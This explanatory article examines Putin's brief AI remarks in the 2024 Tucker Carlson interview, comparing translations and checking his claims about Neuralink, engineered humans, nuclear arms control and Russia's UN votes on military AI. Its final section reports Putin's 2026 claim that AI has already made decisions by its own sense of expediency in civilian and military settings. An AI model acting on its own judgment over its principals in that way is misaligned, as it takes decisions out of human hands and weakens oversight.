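# Putin on AI, Elon Musk and international rules in the 2024 Tucker Carlson interview

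## What Putin said about AI, and where in the interview he said it

On 6 February 2024 the American commentator Tucker Carlson interviewed Russian president Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin. Carlson had hosted a talk show on Fox News from 2016 until the channel dismissed him in April 2023, and had then set up his own online network. Bauder and Burrows reported in *The Kremlin says Vladimir Putin just gave his first interview* (2024) that it was Putin's first interview with a Western media figure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two years earlier. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Carlson got the interview because his position contrasted with that of the traditional "Anglo-Saxon" media. Michigan Public (2024) pointed out that Kremlin propaganda outlets had routinely celebrated Carlson, and that he was seeking renewed relevance after Fox.

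Carlson released the video on 8 February, on his own site and on X (formerly Twitter). It runs for about two hours and seven minutes, with an English voice-over for Putin's Russian. The Kremlin published the official transcript in Russian and English. The English version was posted at 07:00 on 9 February, so some copies give that as the date of the interview. Most of the conversation was about the war in Ukraine, as Carlson said in his introduction. The outline of his questions in Meduza's *Tucker Carlson asks Putin about war in Ukraine, Nord Stream attack* (2024) mentions AI once, in a list of topics.

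The AI passage runs from Carlson's question about "the AI empire" to his next question, about the jailed American reporter Evan Gershkovich. It begins at 1:48:36 and ends at 1:51:07 in Rev's *Tucker Carlson Interviews Vladimir Putin Transcript* (2024), which transcribes the English soundtrack. It lasts two and a half minutes, about 2% of the running time.

### The exchange in order

By then, Carlson had set aside the subject of the war for a while. He had asked Putin what being an Orthodox Christian meant to him, how a leader who has to kill can be a Christian, and whether he saw God at work in the world. The Day's *Putin, in rambling interview, barely lets Tucker Carlson get a word in* called these questions "increasingly esoteric." Putin said that he did not see God at work and that nations rise and decline by laws of their own, citing the Mongol conquerors and the Roman Empire. He said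 Rome took five centuries to fall apart, but change today is much faster.

Carlson asked Putin, "So when does the AI empire start, do you think?" The word "empire" comes from the earlier discussion of Rome, and Carlson seems to have meant that AI might be the next power to rise in the sequence Putin had just described. In the Kremlin's English version, which American Rhetoric's *Interview with Tucker Carlson* (2024) reproduces, Putin laughs and says that the questions are getting more complicated and that answering them takes an expert in big data and AI. He never says when the AI empire might start.

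Putin turned instead to the threats facing mankind. He said genetic research makes it possible to create a "superhuman", engineered to be an athlete, a scientist or a soldier. Then, unprompted, he brought up Elon Musk, who had reportedly already had a chip implanted in a human brain. Putin did not name Neuralink, Musk's company, which makes implants that read brain signals and had announced its first human implant shortly before the interview. Between his opening question and the change of subject, Carlson said only, "What do you think of that?"

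Putin replied that Musk will do as he sees fit, but that he is a smart man and it is necessary to come to terms with him because the process needs rules. He said humanity has to consider what the latest work in genetics and AI will bring. He compared this to nuclear weapons, saying the nuclear powers started to negotiate once mankind felt that its existence was threatened. Nobody can stop research in genetics or AI, he said, any more than anyone could stop gunpowder, but once people recognise the danger, the time will come for an international agreement. Carlson then thanked Putin for his time and asked him to release Gershkovich. He did not ask what the danger from AI was, who would sign the agreement, or what limits Russia would accept for itself.

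### How much of the answer concerns AI

Very little of what Putin says in the AI passage is about AI. He speaks about 260 words in the Kremlin's English version and mentions AI four times. The first mention is in his remark about needing an expert. The other three pair AI with genetics, and the last also adds "any other fields". Putin names no AI system or company that builds one, and he doesn't describe anything specific that AI might do to people. The only danger he describes, the engineered soldier, comes from genetics.

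About 80 of the 260 words are about Musk, whom Putin discussed because of the brain chip. Putin did not mention xAI, the AI company Musk had founded the year before.

The passage tells us little about what Putin knows or thinks about AI in general. The question was loose and came nearly two hours into the conversation, and he said at once that it was one for experts. Everything he says about AI in the passage he also says about genetics, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about AI.

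### The English texts and the Russian

Putin spoke Russian, so every English quotation from the AI passage is a translation. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found that the Kremlin's English text closely matched the voice-over on the video, but it could not hear the Russian underneath. In the AI passage, the match is nearly word for word. Masha Gessen (2024), in *Tucker Carlson Promised an Unedited Putin. The Result Was Boring*, judged that the voice-over was apparently done by translators the Kremlin provided. If so, the two English texts are the same translation, and their agreement does little to confirm its accuracy.

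Two other versions are based on the Russian half of the Kremlin transcript. Reuters made its own translation of the most important sentence, which appears in Faulconbridge's summary in *Tucker Carlson's Putin interview*. *Tucker Carlson — Vladimir Putin*, on the website batmanapollo.ru, is a machine translation of the Russian text and includes the complete AI passage. Machine translation is unreliable for fine shades of meaning, but this one is close to Reuters' version where the two overlap.

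| Point | Kremlin's English, from American Rhetoric | Machine translation of the Russian, from batmanapollo.ru |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's freedom of action | "there's no stopping Elon Musk" | "Musk cannot be stopped" |
| Who should deal with him | "you need to reach an agreement with him" | "We need to somehow agree with him" |
| Rules for his work | "formalized and subjected to certain rules" | "canonized, subject to some rules" |
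| Gunpowder | "impossible to stop the use of gunpowder" | "impossible to hide what gunpowder is from humanity" |
| The future agreement | "the time will come to reach an international agreement" | "the period will come to agree at the interstate level" |

The two phrases about stopping Musk look like translations of the same words, but they differ in tone. English speakers say "there's no stopping him" with admiration, about a person of great energy, whereas "cannot be stopped" is a flat statement that could as easily be a complaint. Putin goes on to call Musk intelligent, so any version has some warmth, but the idiom adds to it.

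The pronoun matters more. "You need to reach an agreement with him" sounds as if Putin were leaving the job to Carlson, or to the United States, and keeping Russia out of it. "We need to" would include Russia, or mankind at large. Russian commonly expresses this kind of need with an impersonal word that names nobody, so it is quite possible that the translators added both pronouns. Neither is therefore reliable evidence of who Putin thought should restrain Musk. The two versions of the sentence also differ in a smaller way. In the Kremlin's English, an agreement is necessary because the process needs rules, while in the machine translation, Musk has to agree that rules are needed.

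Reuters and the machine translation both have Putin saying that it is impossible to hide gunpowder from humanity, which is a point about knowledge spreading whatever governments do. In the Kremlin's English version, it becomes a point about use. The same sentence in that version has him saying that it is impossible to stop research "in genetics or AI", while the machine translation has only research "in one area or another", so a translator may also have added one of the four mentions of AI.

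Rev's punctuation is also a problem. In the Kremlin's English, the statement that mankind faces many threats is followed by a new sentence about what genetic research makes possible. Rev puts the full stop later, which makes genetic research the cause of the threats. This may be nearer to what Putin said, since the machine translation has a colon after the threats and then gives genetic research as the example. Rev's other change is a mistake. It joins Putin's remark that one can roughly predict what will happen to the sentence about nuclear weapons, so that he predicts what will happen once mankind "felt" a nuclear threat.

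The Kremlin transcript and the video also differ outside the AI passage. American Rhetoric notes that one of Carlson's lines appears only in the video and another, about Gershkovich being just a journalist, appears only in the transcript. Carlson's first question misdates Putin's speech on the invasion to 22 February 2022, but *Interview of Russian President Putin to Tucker Carlson* (2024), a copy of the Kremlin's English text, has the correct date, 24 February. Gessen found that the transcript attributes to Carlson words that Putin's interpreter spoke. Gessen also compared the Russian with the English and found that the translators had generally cleaned up Putin's speech, making sense of passages that made none in the original. Something similar happened to his sentence about an agreement on AI.

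### "The time will come"

In the Kremlin's English version of that sentence, Putin says that as soon as we realise that the threat comes from uncontrolled development of AI, genetics or anything else, the time will come to agree internationally on how to regulate it. The Russian seems to have been much messier. Putin starts by saying that an understanding will arise one day, digresses to gunpowder, and then starts again with humanity feeling a threat to itself as a whole.

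The translations differ on what people will come to understand. In Faulconbridge's version, they will understand that nobody can stop this research. In the machine translation, the clause has no verb and is left incomplete. The Kremlin's English is the only version in which they will understand where the threat comes from, which makes the sentence more pointed, and more about AI, than it probably was. It also drops a hedge, "it seems to me", that both versions from the Russian keep. Reuters describes a period in which states will "negotiate", which is weaker than saying they will reach an agreement.

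In all three versions, however, humanity first feels the threat and governments then talk. Putin does not say that humanity feels it yet, so his sentence is a conditional forecast, which is weaker than a call for rules. He gives no date, suggests no forum and makes no offer on Russia's behalf. The only thing he says must be done about AI now is to think about what is coming.

In Putin's account, the nuclear powers felt the danger first and negotiated afterwards, which is the same order he gave for AI. Faulconbridge took him to be suggesting that the nuclear treaties of the Cold War could be a guide, and that is a fair reading. One could argue that the condition for negotiating already holds, since Putin had opened by saying that mankind faces many threats, and a head of state who goes on to talk about extinction presumably cares what other governments do next. But someone who wanted rules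 for AI now would have had every reason to add that governments should not wait this time, and Putin did not.

Putin was more direct about Musk. He said, in the present tense, that the process needs rules and that somebody needs to reach an agreement with Musk, the man in charge of it. "This process" most naturally refers to putting chips into people's brains, which he and Carlson had just mentioned, although he may have meant new technology more broadly. On that reading, Putin wanted rules for brain implants straight away, worked out with one businessman, and expected rules for AI to come later, from talks between states.

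## The claims about Elon Musk, brain implants and engineered humans

Putin's remark about the brain chip was accurate. On 28 January 2024, nine days before the interview, an American named Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance recounts in *The Merge*. Musk announced the operation on X the next day. According to Fortune (2024), he called the product Telepathy and wrote that it let people control a phone or computer "just by thinking".

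Little else was public when Putin spoke. Musk had written that the patient was recovering well and that the implant was picking up signals from his neurons. Neuralink had not named the patient, shown him using the device or published any data. It first identified him on a livestream in March, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*, and the company decided when to give later updates. Putin's hedge, "there are reports", was about right, since the reports all relied on Musk's account.

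### What the implant does

Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. Before the operation, he used a tablet by tapping it with a stick held in his mouth. The surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The chip sits in the skull, in a device about the size of an American quarter, and only the threads enter the brain. They carry more than 1,000 electrodes and are finer than a human hair, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

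When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire, but the signal never reaches the hand. The electrodes detect the small changes in voltage, and the device sends the data wirelessly to a computer, where software called a decoder estimates the intended movement. To train the decoder, the user imagines particular movements while the software records which patterns of firing go with them. It can then turn new patterns into the speed and direction of a cursor, or into a click. The implant only reads from the brain and does not put thoughts, knowledge or skills into it.

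Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, using a game that rewards quick, accurate clicks on targets in a grid. Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first session, a record for a brain-computer interface, and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). The company's engineers score about 10 with an ordinary mouse. He played chess and Civilization VI with friends, and in one week he used the implant for 69 hours.

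In between, the implant partly failed when some of its threads slipped out of Arbaugh's brain in the weeks after surgery, and his best daily score fell to about 2. Arbaugh said 85% of the threads had come loose, Popular Science reported in *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Neuralink changed the software to make better use of the combined activity of many neurons, and his score rose past its earlier level. If his figure is right, he did this with about a seventh of the threads in place. For the second patient, Alex, surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the brain and the implant. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on the second participant reported no thread retraction. On his second day with the device, Alex designed a mount for its charger.

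Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026. One of them, Bradford Smith, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and types using only brain signals. Myle describes another trial in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, in which the implant turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

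On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study used to support an application to sell a device. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) also reported the decision. The company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would run. The implant is still experimental and not on sale.

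Putin mentioned the chip straight after speaking of a "superhuman", but so far the implant has not given anyone superhuman abilities. It lets severely disabled people do some of what others do with a hand or a voice, and Arbaugh's published score was still below that of an engineer using a mouse. Vance's description of AI "fused right into his brain" fits Musk's ambition better than it fits a decoder that moves a cursor.

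### The rules Neuralink already had to follow

Putin said that "this process" needed rules. If he meant brain implants, the United States already regulated them. A company that wants to test a high-risk experimental implant in people must get the FDA's permission by submitting its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must also approve the study, and every participant must give informed consent. The FDA cleared Neuralink's first human trial in May 2023.

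The agency had apparently turned Musk down before that, so "no stopping Elon Musk" is a poor description of Neuralink's history. Reuters reported in March 2023, citing current and former employees, that the FDA had rejected an application from Neuralink in 2022, partly over concern that the threads might move within the brain. Musk had said in 2019 that he hoped to have an implant in a person by the end of 2020, so he was more than three years late.

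The technology was not new either. In 2004 researchers on the BrainGate project, who also needed the FDA's permission, implanted electrodes in Matthew Nagle, a paralysed man in Massachusetts. He then moved a cursor by thought.

US regulation still had gaps. The FDA decides whether a device is safe and effective for a medical purpose, but not whether healthy people should have implants to improve themselves or what a company may do with recordings from someone's brain. US law also did not require Neuralink to list such an early trial in the public registry, which is partly why outsiders depended on Musk's posts. Putin may have had gaps like these in mind, but he mentioned none of them.

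### Engineered athletes, scientists and soldiers

Putin's claim that genetic research already makes it possible to engineer an athlete, scientist or soldier was false in 2024. Scientists could edit human genes, and one had edited embryos that became children, but nobody knew how to edit them to produce such talents.

Most human gene editing treats disease in a patient's own body cells. In December 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses the editing tool CRISPR. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, which technicians edit to make a fetal form of haemoglobin, and then return them to the body. The patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit designed for him alone, to correct a fault in one gene that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia.

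Germline editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and it is unclear whether the girls are resistant. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Putin had a point to the extent that genetically edited people exist, but He Jiankui was trying to disable a single gene with a known function.

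Athletic or scientific ability depends on many genes. Geneticists usually model such a trait as the sum of tiny effects from thousands of DNA variants, plus the effects of environment and chance. Height is the best-studied case and is much simpler to measure than talent. Using data from 5.4 million people, Loïc Yengo and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 12,000 variants explained some 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry. The same year, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found almost 4,000 variants associated with years of schooling, a rough stand-in for academic ability. These variants explained at most 16% of the differences in schooling.

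Changing one or two terms in a sum like that hardly changes the total. A large effect would require editing very many places in one embryo's DNA, and cutting even one can damage a chromosome. Many of the known variants are only markers near the DNA responsible, so editing them would do nothing. Others affect several traits, so a change that improves one may do harm elsewhere.

The best evidence for Putin's claim is that a few single genes have large effects. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won seven Olympic medals, had an inherited mutation that gave him unusually many red blood cells. People with two faulty copies of the gene SCN9A feel no pain. The researchers who identified the cause in 2006 began with a boy in Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms, and who died after jumping off a roof. Soldiers with this condition would be a liability because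 they could not tell when they were wounded. An embryo edited in 2024 would also not be old enough to enlist until the 2040s.

Putin described a real line of research as though it had already succeeded. So far, parents can buy only embryo selection. By 2025 American companies were offering to rank IVF embryos by their predicted risk of disease and, in some cases, by predicted intelligence. This alters no genes, and the gains are small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of several embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Peter Visscher and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that editing many genetic variants at once could become feasible within three decades, and calculated that it could in theory greatly reduce the risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's.

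Putin also did not mention the existing rules on heritable editing. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to bar the FDA from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable edits. Britain prohibits pregnancies using such embryos, and China made implanting them a crime after the He case. In 2019 the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature. In 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, while start-ups in the United States raised money to research its use in preventing inherited disease.

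Putin had made the point about soldiers years earlier. In October 2017 he told a youth festival in Sochi that people would soon be able to alter the genetic code and design a human being with chosen traits, such as a brilliant mathematician, a brilliant musician or a soldier who fights without fear, compassion, regret or pain. He said this could be more frightening than a nuclear bomb, and that science must not lose its moral foundations. His answer to Carlson therefore looks like an old talking point with Musk's chip added. The main change is that in 2017 he was warning about the near future, while in 2024 he said the superhuman was "now possible", at least in the Kremlin's English version.

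### The public record on Musk and Putin

In October 2022, the political scientist Ian Bremmer reported that Musk had told him of a conversation with Putin about Ukraine. Musk denied the report and said he had spoken to Putin only once, about eighteen months earlier, about space.

In September 2023 Putin called Musk an "outstanding person" at an economic forum in Vladivostok. The New Daily, an Australian news site, linked the praise to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, and said that Musk had blocked access during a Ukrainian military operation. That claim first appeared in an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published days before the forum. Isaacson then corrected it. Starlink was already unavailable around Crimea, and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Russia benefited from Musk's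 decision in either version, but Putin praised him as a talented businessman and said he had succeeded partly with the support of the American state. That fits badly with what Putin told Carlson five months later, because a government can restrain a businessman who depends on its support.

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed current and former American, European and Russian officials, reported that Musk and Putin had been talking regularly since late 2022. It also reported that Putin had once asked Musk not to activate Starlink over Taiwan, as a favour to the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Peskov, Putin's spokesman, denied the regular contact and said there had been a single telephone call, about space and technology, which matches what Musk had said in 2022. Musk did not answer the paper's request for comment. No public recording or document has settled the matter, so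 the report does not establish whether Putin already knew Musk well when he said that somebody needed to come to terms with him.

Putin praised Musk again after the interview. In April 2025 he told students in Moscow that people as devoted to an idea as Musk is to Mars are rare, and he compared Musk's ideas with those of Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space programme. On 28 October 2026 he called Musk a "real genius" for developing Starlink, while an official was showing him satellites for Rassvet, Russia's planned competitor, according to The Moscow Times' *‘A Real Genius’* (2026). GZERO Media's explanation for the 2024 praise was that keeping the owner of X and Starlink "buttered up is smart", which could also apply to these remarks.

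Putin's 2026 praise of Musk came just after a dispute over who controls Starlink in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had lost full use of the service for more than a week (CBS News, *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*). Musk at first said that the US government decided such limits. Once full speed returned on 24 October, he said that SpaceX had simply enforced its terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (PBS News, 2026) also reports that he took responsibility. He then also cited a fear that Russia might shoot down SpaceX's satellites (Meduza, 2026, *Putin calls Elon Musk a ‘genius’ for Starlink*).

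Musk's last two explanations are compatible, since he may have enforced the terms because he feared retaliation. If so, Russia had influenced his decision by threatening his property, which is hard to reconcile with Putin's claim that Musk "will do as he sees fit". The evidence for this is Musk's own account, which he had already changed once.

Putin himself described the relationship as cooperation. He said Russia was in close contact with its American partners, including Musk, because operators in orbit must not interfere with one another and need "a certain discipline and order". A week earlier, American diplomats had accused Russia of recklessly steering a military satellite close to one that supplied Ukraine with intelligence, a charge Russia called absurd. Putin's remarks about orbit resemble what he told Carlson about finding common ground with Musk and setting rules, but this time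 he was discussing satellites and counted Russia among the parties.

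## The case for international rules, and Russia's record on them

Putin compared AI to gunpowder to argue that nobody can stop research on it, and to nuclear weapons to argue that governments will eventually agree on rules for it. The nuclear talks are his only precedent for such an agreement, and they took longer and achieved less than he suggested.

### Gunpowder

Governments could not contain the knowledge of how to make gunpowder. A Chinese military manual gave formulas for it in 1044, and by 1267 the English friar Roger Bacon was describing it in Europe. But governments later agreed to limit one of its uses. In 1868 Russia, whose army had developed an exploding bullet, invited other powers to St Petersburg, where they renounced exploding bullets weighing less than 400 grams because these made soldiers' wounds worse for no military benefit. So even if Putin is right that nobody can stop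 research, states can restrict what people do with the results, which supports his case for international rules.

AI may be easier to stop than gunpowder was. Anyone could mix charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre, whereas training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States has used this bottleneck to restrict sales to China and Russia. Putin's claim holds better for published ideas and downloadable models, since nobody can recall the copies. Genetics is also a counterexample, because many countries banned human cloning after Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is no credible report of anyone having cloned a person.

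### The nuclear precedent

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and governments quickly recognised the danger. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to work out how to rid the world of atomic weapons. An American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was in place. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

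The first treaty limiting nuclear tests was signed in August 1963, 18 years after the first explosion and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries getting nuclear weapons, followed in 1968, and the United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, reaching a peak of about 70,000 warheads. If international rules on AI also took 18 years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they would arrive in late 2040.

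Putin's account skips the hardest part, the years when the superpowers saw the danger but could not agree. Recognising the threat was only one of the conditions for agreement. By 1963 both sides also had large arsenals, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

The agreements also left gaps. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it.

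Russia was pulling back from nuclear agreements when Putin offered them as a model. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, although Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. In November 2023, three months before the interview, he signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban nuclear test explosions everywhere, including underground. His reason was that the United States had never ratified the treaty, which has still not come into force. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

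### Counting missiles and counting chips

Nuclear agreements worked best where each side could check on the other. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged lists identifying every missile by number, and each watched the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors could visit a base, pick a missile and count the covered warheads on it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can build a nuclear bomb.

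The closest equivalent in AI is the chip. Large clusters of chips are difficult to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Putin spoke about AI's power demand at the Valdai forum in October 2026, saying that a human brain runs on 20 watts while AI systems need infrastructure on the scale of nuclear or hydroelectric power stations, according to Ильина (2026), in *Путин ответил на вопрос, использует ли он ИИ*.

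A warhead is always a weapon, but the same chip can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or answer homework questions. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually do this in six largely independent ways. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A monitoring device might record a sample of a chip's work, which inspectors would then rerun on a computer they trusted to check that it matched what the owner had declared. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a government determined to cheat.

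Small computers are harder to regulate. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster of more than about 16 leading chips. Sixteen such chips fit in two servers. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

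States can sign a treaty that nobody can check, but the precedent is bad. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

The nuclear comparison is still stronger than these difficulties suggest. The superpowers negotiated while they were arming against each other and fighting through allies in Vietnam, so they did not need to trust each other to negotiate. They also began with what they could verify. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree how many inspections each would allow. A first AI treaty could likewise cover only the largest computing clusters and exempt ordinary research. It would not need every country to join, because the companies building the most capable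 models are mostly in the United States and China. In November 2024 the presidents of those two countries agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a small step with no means of verification, but it fits Putin's forecast that rivals will reach agreement on a danger they both recognise.

### A deal with Musk or a treaty between states

Putin proposed persuasion rather than international rules for Musk. "Search for ways to persuade him," he said, in the English version that NDTV quoted. A deal with Musk would bind only him and his companies, not other makers of brain implants or the AI companies that compete with his.

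Putin went from Musk to the nuclear powers without saying how an agreement between governments would apply to the companies developing the technology. Nuclear arms control never depended on persuading a businessman, because governments owned the weapons. Space law is a better model for private technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both Russia and the United States, makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Under a similar rule for AI, other countries would take their complaints about Musk to Washington, and his willingness to compromise would matter much less.

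### AI as a contest between countries

Before the interview, Putin had usually talked about AI as a race Russia must not lose. On 1 September 2017 he told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia led it would share its knowledge, as it shared nuclear technology. He also predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones and that the side with the better drones would win (Meyer, 2017). Musk responded on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

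In November 2023, ten weeks before he met Carlson, Putin said the West must not have a monopoly on AI. The Express Tribune's *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports that he complained that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture. In response, he proposed a more ambitious Russian AI strategy.

These remarks are compatible with support for a treaty. Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI, which gave it a good reason to want limits on them. But Putin used the claim that AI is unstoppable mainly to argue for building more of it. At Valdai in November 2024, he said AI was "impossible to ban" and that Russia must develop a "sovereign" AI based on national algorithms and laws. Meduza (2024) reported that the education ministry promptly rewrote a patriotic lesson so that pupils in grades 8 to 11 could study these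 lines.

### Russia's votes at the United Nations

Governments were already discussing rules for one dangerous use of AI, autonomous weapons, when Putin spoke to Carlson in 2024. These weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

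In late 2023 Austria and other countries proposed a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. It mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report, and it banned nothing. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that Russia voted against the resolution on 22 December, together with Belarus, India and Mali. The United States voted in favour and China abstained. Putin gave his interview less than seven weeks later.

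Russia's delegate had explained the vote in advance, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). He said the Geneva group was the only suitable forum and that moving the subject elsewhere would undermine the group. He argued that the weapons could do some tasks better than human operators and make fewer errors. He also held that existing humanitarian law already covered them and needed no updating. Russia therefore opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium on the weapons or "the technologies used to create them".

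The American delegate at the same meeting made a similar argument about the forum, calling the CCW uniquely appropriate, and said the time was not right to negotiate a binding treaty. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia was defending a forum in which it, like every other participating country, had a veto. Russia also ruled out a treaty altogether, whereas the Americans objected to the timing.

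Russia kept voting against such resolutions after the interview. The First Committee in the table is the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a vote.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| First Committee, November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against |
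| First Committee, November 2025 | Military uses of AI | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| First Committee, November 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |

Only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in opposing the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States had switched from supporting a resolution on military AI to joining Russia in opposing it, out of concern that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

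Russia also voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems, which asked nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons and encouraged governments to study the risks jointly. This resolution is the closest match to what Putin told Carlson, since it concerns both AI and nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly passed another resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, by 164 votes to 6. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia as an additional sponsor. This is so inconsistent with Russia's other votes that it may be a clerical error.

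Russia has been more cooperative about civilian AI. In March 2024, six weeks after the interview, it let an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI pass the UN General Assembly without a vote. That September it distanced itself from the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. Russia had proposed an amendment to the wider package of agreements that would have ruled out UN interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly set it aside. When the Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, Russia did not force a vote, and in February 2026 it voted for the panel's 40 members while the United States voted against. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules, and the Assembly excluded military AI from both.

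Russia has also worked through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. Бурков reported in *Искусственный интеллект в России, международный форсайт, Альянс БРИКС по развитию ИИ* that Putin had announced a BRICS alliance for developing AI. In July 2025 the group's leaders called for global governance of AI with the UN at its centre, respect for national sovereignty and better access for poorer countries. This suits Russia, which the British government had left out of its AI safety summit in 2023. Together with the UN votes, Russia's work through BRICS suggests that it will accept international discussion of AI as long as the result is voluntary and does not restrict its armed forces.

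### What Putin said in 2026

Putin spoke about AI at greater length at Valdai on 1 October 2026. He repeated that nobody can stop technical progress, but this time he described dangers that come from AI itself. He said AI had already made decisions based on its own understanding of what was expedient, in both civilian and military use. Citing unnamed experts, he also warned of a "digital totalitarianism" in which people use algorithms tuned to their own interests to make everyone else alike. Both remarks appear in *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), an article in Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper.

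Life.ru's *«Последнее слово — за человеком»* (2026) reports that later in the session he called AI a tool in human hands and said that the final decision must certainly rest with a person. He also said it would be "very good" to work out rules in good time, in the interests of all humanity. In 2024 he had expected humanity to feel the threat before governments talked. Wanting the rules early is a real change, although he expressed it as a wish and the article mentions no draft or forum.

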